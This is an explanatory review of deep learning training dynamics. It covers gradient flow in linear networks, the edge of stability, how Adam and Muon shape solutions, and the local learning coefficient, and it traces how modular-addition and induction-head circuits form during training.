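Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, with no nonlinearity. On input x it outputs abx, and the target is sx, where s is the strength of the relationship the network has to learn. On input 1, the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the steps are infinitely small, gradient descent becomes a pair of differential equations, known as gradient flow:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

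db/dt = a(s − ab)

Call the product u = ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). Weights that start equal stay equal, so a² and b² are both u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows slowly while it is small, fastest at half the target, and slowly again near the end. With s = 1 and a start of u = 0.01, the speed is 0.02 at first and 0.5 at the halfway point. The learning curve is therefore a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. Solving the equation gives the time at which u reaches half the target:

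t = (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

Starting from u₀ = 0.01, a component of strength 4 reaches half its target at time 0.75, and one of strength 1 reaches half its target at time 2.30. At time 0.75, the weaker component has reached only 4% of its target.

This order comes from having two layers. A single weight w would obey dw/dt = s − w, and starting from zero it would reach half its target s at time 0.69, whatever the value of s. With two layers, each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other, and this effect is stronger when s is larger.

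Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that the same equation describes much larger linear networks. They use the singular value decomposition to split the table of correlations between inputs and outputs into components. Each component pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the components, each component has its own a and b and follows the equation independently. In simulations that started from small random weights, the curves still came close to the formula.

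When training starts from random weights, the components compete for the same hidden units. Suppose there is one hidden unit and two components, of strengths 4 and 1. The gradient is zero when the weights represent only the weak component, but any trace of the strong component grows and displaces the weak one. The only stable outcome is to represent the strong component. In general, a network with k hidden units keeps the k strongest components.

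### What the starting weights determine

Under these two equations, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so gradient flow also conserves the difference a² − b².

The first unit of the four-weight network is a network of this kind, because its ReLU is on for input 1. Its weights start at 0.5 and 0.4, so the difference between their squares is 0.0900. After one step of size 0.1, the weights are 0.532 and 0.44, and the difference is 0.0894. A finite step multiplies the difference by 1 − η²(s − ab)², which is 0.9936 here, so smaller steps preserve it better.

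Infinitely many pairs of weights have a product of 1, and the conservation law determines which pair training reaches. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0.4, the output starts at 0.2 and gradient flow ends at about 1.02 and 0.98. If they start at 2 and 0.1, the output also starts at 0.2, but gradient flow ends at about 2.06 and 0.49. The two networks compute the same function as each other both before and after training, but their weights differ.

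The law exists because doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Simon and colleagues describe how such symmetries lead to similar laws in nonlinear networks. A ReLU unit has the same rescaling symmetry, and rotating the query and key matrices of an attention head together leaves every score unchanged. Large networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. SGD breaks the laws weakly and in predictable ways.

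### Lazy and rich training

The starting weights also affect whether the network forms new features. In the equation for u, the factor a² + b² is the tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step changes the output. As u grows from 0.01 to 1, the kernel grows from 0.02 to 2.

Now suppose that both weights start at 10, and we subtract the starting output of 100 so that the network again begins at zero. For the network to output 1, the weights only have to reach 10.05, and the kernel grows by 1%. Because the kernel is almost constant, components of strengths 4 and 1 get halfway at nearly the same time, so the strong one no longer comes first.

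Researchers call training lazy when the weights barely move and rich when the network forms features. In the lazy regime, all of training can be predicted from the gradients at the start. The network behaves like linear regression on features set by its random starting weights.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by repeating an experiment that Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues published in 2019. A "student" network with 200 ReLU units learns to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is the average contribution of its units, multiplied by an output scale. To change the output by 1, the average contribution has to change by only 1/30 at scale 30 but by 10 at scale 0.1. At scale 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved. At scale 0.1, the weights grew and turned until they clustered around the directions of the teacher's three units. Both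 students learned to imitate the teacher's outputs, but the teacher's features could be found only in the weights of the student trained at scale 0.1.

Very wide networks can train in either regime, depending on how the starting weights shrink as the width grows. Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, but theories based on them often overestimate how many examples real networks need, which suggests that ordinary training is not lazy. Fine-tuning may be closer to lazy training, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models change almost linearly during it.

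### Step size and the edge of stability

Real training takes finite steps, and their size affects where it ends. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

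In the two-weight network with target 1, the relevant curvature at a perfect fit is a² + b², which is 2 for weights 1 and 1 but 4.25 for weights 2 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the limit for stable curvature is 4, so gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not the second. If it starts from 2 and 0.6, the product ab swings between about 0.75 and 1.24, and every step shrinks a² − b² because the error is never zero. After five steps, this difference has fallen from 3.64 to 3.41. A perfect fit with the new difference has a curvature below 4, and the swings begin to die down. Gradient flow from the same start would have kept the difference at 3.64 and ended at 1.97 and 0.51, where the curvature is 4.15.

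In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues study the same kind of self-correction in practical architectures. They track the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, which tends to rise during training for reasons theory has not yet explained. In one run, a vision transformer learned to classify small photographs with a step size of 0.01, and the sharpness reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below the limit and the oscillations shrank. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell overall, a regime known as the edge of stability.

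The explanation lies in a term that textbook analyses leave out. If the weights are displaced from their average position w by a distance x along the sharpest direction v, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xS·v + ½x²·∇S

The middle term changes sign with every swing and averages out. The last term contains x², which is always positive, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Averaging over the oscillations gives an equation that Cohen and colleagues call the central flow:

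dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillations. As long as the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, only one value of σ² holds it at 2/η, and the central flow uses that value. When several directions are unstable, a similar equation penalises the curvature along all of them. In the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the path of gradient descent long after ordinary gradient flow had drifted away.

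The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Cohen and colleagues leave the extension to random batches open. Even so, the match shows that step size affects more than the speed of training. A larger step restricts training to flatter regions, so it can lead to different weights.

### What Adam and Muon change

Most large models don't train with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its recent gradients and v of their squares. Apart from a correction in the early steps, its update is

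w → w − η · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with consistently small gradients therefore moves about as far as one with consistently large gradients. Muon is a newer rule that developers now use for large models such as DeepSeek-V4. It also averages recent gradients, but it treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, splits it into components by singular value decomposition and sets all their strengths to 1.

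In the two-weight network, let z be the speed at which each of the two equal weights grows, so du/dt = 2√u · z. Under gradient flow, z is √u(s − u), which is tiny at the start. Without the averaging, Adam and Muon both keep z at 1 until the product u reaches its target s. For Adam, this requires each component to have its own weights. The table gives the time to reach half the target from u = 0.01.

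| Update rule | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.75 | 2.30 |
| Adam or Muon without averaging | 1.31 | 0.61 |

Because the speed of 1 is arbitrary, the rows can be compared by the order in which the components finish, but not by their times. Both components now grow at the same rate, and the weak one finishes first because it has less far to go. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes this as the loss of gradient descent's simplicity bias, its tendency to build up a solution one component at a time.

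These rules can also quickly remove components that the data do not support. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) compare several rules within one framework and include components whose target is zero. In the two-weight network, gradient flow takes until time 50 to halve such a component from 0.01, while simplified Muon removes it completely by time 0.1. They also point out that when the data fully determine the target, all the rules reach the same function by different paths.

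Optimisers that fit the same data can learn different functions only if more than one function fits the data. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix with only three components from measurements that infinitely many other matrices also fit. Gradient descent and Muon came much closer to the hidden matrix than Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every step size at which it fitted the measurements. A version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number reduced the error to 0.20. Adam's solutions also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions contribute substantially to a matrix.

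Singh attributes about 30% of Adam's disadvantage to its dependence on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step is also proportional to (1, 0). In coordinates rotated by 30 degrees, the same gradient is (0.87, 0.5), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1), which is longer and points in a different direction. A gradient descent step would rotate with the coordinates.

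This matters for attention heads because of their rotation symmetry, which means that rotating a head's query and key matrices together doesn't change its function. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The two models in a pair differed at the start by such a rotation, so they computed the same function, and they saw the same data in the same order. Under SGD, they kept computing the same function, apart from rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query-key matrices were 56% apart. A head's query-key matrix, the product of its query and key weights, determines where it attends, so the heads had learned different computations because of a starting rotation that had no effect on the loss. Adam's changes to these matrices also had a higher effective rank, 17.1 compared with 12.3 for SGD.

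It is less clear whether learning many directions at once helps or harms. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The model trained with SGD handled the new step nearly as well as the trained step of 2, and relied mainly on one head. The model trained with Muon used both heads more evenly and did badly on the new step. The researchers infer that the Muon model had learned the steps more separately.

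In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more realistic models, GPT-2 with 124 million and 354 million parameters. The versions trained with Muon coped better with misspelled text than those trained with Adam, and did better after fine-tuning on new data. In the smaller model, the average effective rank of the activations was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In both papers, Muon spreads what the model learns over more directions. But the papers test different kinds of generalisation, and Ruan and colleagues didn't compare against SGD, because it doesn't train GPT-2 models effectively.

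*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives further evidence that optimisers leave lasting differences in the weights. It reports a mismatch when Muon fine-tunes a model trained with Adam, or the reverse, and traces this to the different kinds of weights they favour. Adam tends to keep a weight matrix's largest entry small, while Muon tends to keep its largest singular value small. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the solutions they produce. If the optimiser changes the solution, a circuit found in a model trained with SGD may not form in the same model trained with Adam.

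### Detecting stages of training

With two components of strengths 4 and 1, the loss shows the stages of learning. It starts at 8.45, falls to about 0.4 as the strong component nears its target, and approaches zero only later. When a network learns many things at overlapping times, the loss curve may not separate them, so researchers have looked for other signals.

One comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume they fill shrinks roughly as

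volume ∝ ε^λ

If the loss is a² + b², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. In the two-weight network, the loss depends only on the product of the weights, so the low-loss weights near (1, 1) form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each direction adds ½ to λ if the loss rises as the square of the distance, ¼ if it rises as the fourth power, and nothing if it stays constant. A rising λ therefore means that the data constrain more of the weights.

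Researchers cannot measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions, so they estimate λ from how much the loss rises on average when the weights move randomly around their trained values. During this process, the weights are also pulled towards low loss and back towards their trained values. A smaller average rise gives a lower estimate of λ.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate of λ while training a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common phrases. Over the next two stages, it formed induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. Runs with different random seeds had similar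 stages. One weakness is that the theory defines λ only at a minimum, which a network in the middle of training hasn't reached, although the estimates were stable in practice.

According to Barez and colleagues, this evidence is largely retrospective, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced a version of the coefficient for parts of a network, such as single heads, so researchers can ask whether λ follows particular mechanisms.

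In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on Pythia-1B at 154 training checkpoints. They first used interventions to identify a circuit for closing nested brackets. They then measured how sharply the model's predictions change with the weights of each of its 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers), which is the main ingredient of λ when the changes are small. Changes in this measure between checkpoints correlated at 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect. Much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weak evidence about which component is changing.

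Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the standard way of estimating λ. At its usual settings, the random wandering moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer stayed near the trained network. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Earlier work had applied such methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters without a known circuit to check them against.

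### From toy networks to real ones

Most of the exact results concern networks that are not used in practice. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a nonlinear network on a task with tree-like categories and found similar curves, but they warned that the match was "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Their finding supports the general pattern, but not the precise learning times.

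The edge of stability has transferred best to practical architectures. A one-line calculation gives the limit of 2/η, and the sharpness of several of these architectures settles close to it. The central flow also predicts the path of the weights, though only for training without random batches. Singh's result transfers reasonably well too, since pairs of models trained with Adam still diverged at the width of GPT-2 Small.

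The strong-first order is harder to carry over to language models because it belongs to gradient descent from small starting weights, while language models are trained with Adam or Muon, both of which weaken it. Solvable models with real nonlinearities exist, but according to Simon and colleagues, each captures only part of the behaviour and no framework unites them. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, an introduction to the theory of deep learning, describes the progress up to 2025 as "a few disjoint islands that are yet to be linked".

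The theories that do transfer predict overall quantities, such as the sharpness, but not which function each attention head will learn. Simon and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to build a theory that tracks the individual weights of a practical system. In the two-weight network, a single number, s, summarizes everything about the data that affects training. No comparable summary is known for a language model's training text, so nobody can yet calculate which circuits the data and the update rule will produce.

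## Two mechanisms followed from training to finished circuit

Researchers have worked out much of the path from the first update to the finished weights for two small mechanisms. One adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The other is the induction head, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, where it predicts the sum.

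The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Every update used all the training pairs. The update rule was AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. At their settings, the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step.

The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 steps, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

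The trained model adds by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they repeat. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
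3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The model does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before. So 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum of the two angles. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1, which is the right answer because 8 is 1 modulo 7.

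| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequencies 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency picks the right answer by a margin of only 0.38, and adding the others widens the margin to 3.5. Modulo 113, a single frequency is much less reliable. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two together rule it out. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

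### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The first evidence came from the weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later layers made significant use of just five. The matrix of weights from the MLP neurons to the 113 scores was built almost entirely from the same five frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduced it with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

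The activations matched the weights. Projecting the MLP activations onto those ten directions gave the cosine and sine of w(a+b), as the identities require, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Two of the attention heads carry out part of the multiplication. Each head's share of attention on a rather than b varies as a wave and multiplies the values, which are also waves.

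The researchers then used ablations to test whether the model depends on this structure. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP activations raised the loss from 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

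Few explanations of a trained network are this complete, though 79 neurons don't fit the simple formula and the five waves leave about 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained. The model works better without that remainder, so it probably doesn't contain an important mechanism. Four more models with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the specific frequencies varied.

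### The circuit forms before the accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only the sum waves at the five final frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the scores. Excluded loss should be high for a model that relies on the circuit and low for one that has memorised its training pairs, because memorisation isn't concentrated in a few frequencies.

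| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. Until then, the memorised answers interfered with the circuit on new pairs. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. In their experiments, models trained without weight decay or some other regularisation never grokked. In models with enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without a delay.

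Weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking, though. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found it in a network without attention, trained by plain gradient descent on the squared error with no regularisation. Weight decay and adaptive optimisers made it happen sooner and with less data.

The progress measures also depend on hindsight, because calculating them requires the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) objects that such measures describe training only at a high level and do not explain the underlying dynamics.

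A newer measure, from *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), doesn't need the final frequencies. It calculates what share of the variation in each hidden unit's activations, across all pairs, depends only on the sum a + b. A unit that computes cos(wa)cos(wb) scores one half, because this product is an equal mixture of a wave in a + b and a wave in a − b. Subtracting sin(wa)sin(wb) removes the wave in a − b and raises the score to 1. The measure still requires knowing that the answer depends on the sum, so it would be hard to apply to a task whose structure nobody understands.

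### Deriving the waves from training

Why should training produce waves at all? Most attempts to answer this use a network simpler than the transformer, with one hidden layer, no attention, and units that square their totals. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task in such a network. Each unit's input weights are one wave for the first number and another for the second. If x = wa + φ₁ and y = wb + φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases, or starting points, of the two waves, the unit outputs

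(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x − y) + cos(x + y)

Only the last term contains the sum a + b. The unit's output weights form a third wave, with phase φ₃. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, multiplying the last term by this wave gives a score that contains ½cos(w(a+b−c)) with no phase left over. All the other terms keep phases that differ from unit to unit, so they nearly cancel when summed over enough units. Gromov wrote down the formula for these weights without deriving it from the training process, then checked trained networks and found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero.

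Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave a reason why training might favour such weights. The margin on a pair is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one. They looked for the weights that maximise the smallest margin over all pairs, given a limit on the total size of the weights. They proved that, in a sufficiently wide network, every such solution has a single frequency in each neuron and uses every frequency at least once. Weights without this structure can still get every pair right, but their smallest margin is lower.

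As the penalty on large weights becomes very small, the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest margin, but gradient descent may not reach those weights. The proof also requires the complete set of pairs and an unusual penalty that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, where ordinary weight decay uses squares. The transformers used between three and five of the 56 frequencies, which doesn't fit the prediction that every frequency appears. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in earlier work, one-layer MLPs used every frequency and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

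In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) follow the path of training as well as its end point. They start all the weights very close to zero and divide training into two alternating steps. In the first, every neuron that is still tiny turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, while the loss stays flat. In the second, some neurons become large and the loss drops, leaving a different remaining error.

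For modular addition, the first step can be solved exactly. A tiny neuron turns into waves of a single frequency, and their phases satisfy the condition that Gromov built in by hand. The frequency is the strongest one in the encoding, the list of numbers that represents each input. Once some neurons have learned it, the same calculation applies with that frequency removed, so the network learns the strongest frequencies first, as linear networks do with their components.

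To test this, Kunin and colleagues used addition modulo 20 and an encoding made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. In their formula, the loss at each plateau is the sum of the squared strengths of the waves not yet learned, divided by 20. This gives 6.56 at the start, 1.56 after the first wave, 0.31 after the second and 0 after the third. Trained by gradient descent, the network learned the waves in the predicted order, and its loss stayed close to the calculated curve.

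The calculation also shows why the plateaus are long. The useful part of a neuron's output multiplies three weights, two from the inputs and one to the output, so a tiny neuron of size r grows at a rate proportional to r². In the two-weight network, the rate was proportional to r. If the constants of proportionality are equal, r takes 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1 with two weights and 99 with three.

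This derivation by Kunin and colleagues assumes that neurons with the same frequency become large together. They have proved that their two-step scheme matches gradient flow for a simpler kind of linear network, but not for modular addition, where the evidence for the match is the simulation.

### Which frequency each neuron learns

The usual encoding represents each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. All frequencies are equally strong in this encoding, so it gives no reason for one to be learned before another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns.

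Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the error in its phase condition. While the weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

where p is the modulus. D itself moves towards zero. These equations involve no other frequency and no other neuron, so every frequency grows on its own, and the one with a larger start or a smaller phase error pulls ahead. Suppose two frequencies both have D = 0, and α is √2 times β in each, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one starts twice as strong as the other, it will be 11 times as strong by the time it has grown tenfold.

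He and colleagues derived this for squaring units, but their experiments used ReLU. With 512 ReLU neurons and addition modulo 23, every neuron ended up with one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. When they replaced the ReLU in the trained network with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. Cubing reduced it to about 4%, the same as guessing. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons, so a theory of squaring units can help explain ReLU networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also finds that squaring units are enough for a network to generalise on this task.

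All these derivations assume that the network trains on every pair. With no test pairs, there can be no delay between learning the training pairs and generalising, so the proofs explain the waves but not grokking. He and colleagues studied grokking empirically by training on 75% of the pairs. They found that all the frequencies in a neuron first grew together, producing a rough version of the solution that fitted the training pairs. At that point, the network got a test pair right if the training set contained the same two numbers in the opposite order. It failed on all other test pairs until weight decay had removed the weaker frequencies.

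This account broadly agrees with the one from the transformer, except in the timing of the weight changes. The total size of the weights was already falling in the transformer while the circuit formed, but it was still growing in He and colleagues' network when test loss began to drop sharply.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to longer sums and to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Waves are then a special case of more general building blocks called irreducible representations, which the network again learns one at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also proves that gradient flow selects such building blocks for any finite group.

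A network with one hidden layer needs many more neurons to add longer lists of numbers. Marchetti and colleagues' formula gives 336 hidden neurons for adding two numbers modulo 113 and 5,376 for adding five. Deeper networks need far fewer because they can add in stages. The researchers constructed weights that work for these deeper networks but didn't prove that training finds them, though one experiment with recurrent networks gave partial evidence that it does.

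### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the transformer leads it to learn a different algorithm. They call the rotation method the Clock. When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the model still placed the numbers on circles but then averaged the two points, a method they call the Pizza.

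On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. To find the sum, the model only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, but no multiplication.

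The Pizza works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. More generally, the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides. The model makes up for this by using several circles. It got 33% of pairs right with one circle and 91% with three.

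Both algorithms can get every pair right, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's scores and gradients. Taken one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention model's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. If the model averages the two numbers' embeddings, the gradient of a score should be the same with respect to either embedding. The average similarity between the two gradients was 99% in the fixed-attention model and 33% in the standard one.

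Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Models switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention became stronger, and wider models needed stronger attention to switch. Many models used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. The test for circularity was strict, but the Clock is clearly not the only solution that models learn.

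*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza differ less than they seem to. If each of the two input numbers is a point on a circle, the pair is a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and addition maps the torus to a single circle. On this hypothesis, the Clock and the Pizza compute the same map in different steps. Even if that is right, the steps matter for predicting which inputs will give the weakest scores.

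The two algorithms also limit how far the proofs reach. The networks in the proofs have no attention, and He and colleagues' version has a weakness like the Pizza's. When it adds a and b, the wrong answers 2a and 2b each get half as large a boost as the right one. Each part of the explanation therefore has its own kind of support, and often its own network:

| Step | How researchers know it | Network |
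|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations become waves | Observed | Transformers and MLPs |
| The transformer adds by rotation | Inferred from the waves, then confirmed by ablation | Transformers with normal attention |
| A formula for weights that solve the task | Constructed, then found in trained networks | One hidden layer |
| One frequency per neuron gives the largest margin | Proved | One hidden layer of squaring units, all pairs |
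| The order of learning and each neuron's frequency | Derived with approximations, then confirmed in simulations | The same, with tiny starting weights |
| Memorisation, then a circuit, then cleanup | Observed | Transformers and MLPs, with some pairs held out |
| Stronger attention favours the Clock | Observed | One-layer transformers |

### An induction head on five tokens

Suppose the text so far is D A B C A. The last token, A, was followed by B earlier, so B is a good guess for the next token. An induction head makes this kind of guess for any tokens, including pairs the model never saw during training.

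A single attention layer cannot do this. The head at the final A would have to find the position after the earlier A. When it looks at that position, it sees only a B, with no sign of what came before. The circuit therefore uses two heads in successive layers:

1. At every position, the first head attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B now also contains the information "the token before me was A".
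2. At the final A, the second head's query represents the current token. Its keys represent the copied tokens, so the query matches the key at B. The head attends there, reads the identity of B and raises its score.

| Position | Token | Previous token, copied by the first head | Match with the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 |

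If a match adds 5 to the attention score, softmax gives position 3 a share of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. In the weights, this requires the second head's query-key matrix to read what the first head's output-value matrix writes.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tested whether this circuit could be recovered from weights alone. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on sequences where one special token appears twice. The model has to repeat whatever followed that token the first time. They then split the weights into rank-one pieces with stochastic parameter decomposition.

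The result matched the expected circuit. One piece was enough for each of the two query matrices, the two key matrices and the first value matrix. The pieces were needed almost exclusively at the positions where the circuit would use them, such as the second head's query at the final token. The second value matrix used 11 pieces, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, and a single piece can carry only one number.

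Christensen and Smith also tested how the first head finds the previous position. When they removed the position information from the query, the head's attention to the correct token fell from 1.0 to 0.09. With only the needed pieces of the decomposition, the second layer's attention was almost the same as in the original model, but the first layer's differed noticeably. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from ablations, and that it is hard to establish the true mechanism even in a model this small.

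### How the head appears

Induction heads form abruptly in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a short window of training in which they appear while several other things change, including in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers suspected that the heads caused the other changes.

They first looked for an outside cause and found none. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. They also compared the model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after the window. The later model predicted worse when a token was followed by something different from what had followed it earlier in the text, as one would expect if the model had begun to copy. The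 researchers call this comparison anecdotal. Since all these changes happened together, the timing alone doesn't show which caused which.

A smaller, controlled experiment isolates the heads better. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label an item by finding a matching example earlier in the input. Each input contained two of five possible labels. The models first learned to pick one of the two at random, and then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%. The researchers tracked the heads by measuring attention to the right label minus attention to the wrong one, and this difference rose just as the loss fell.

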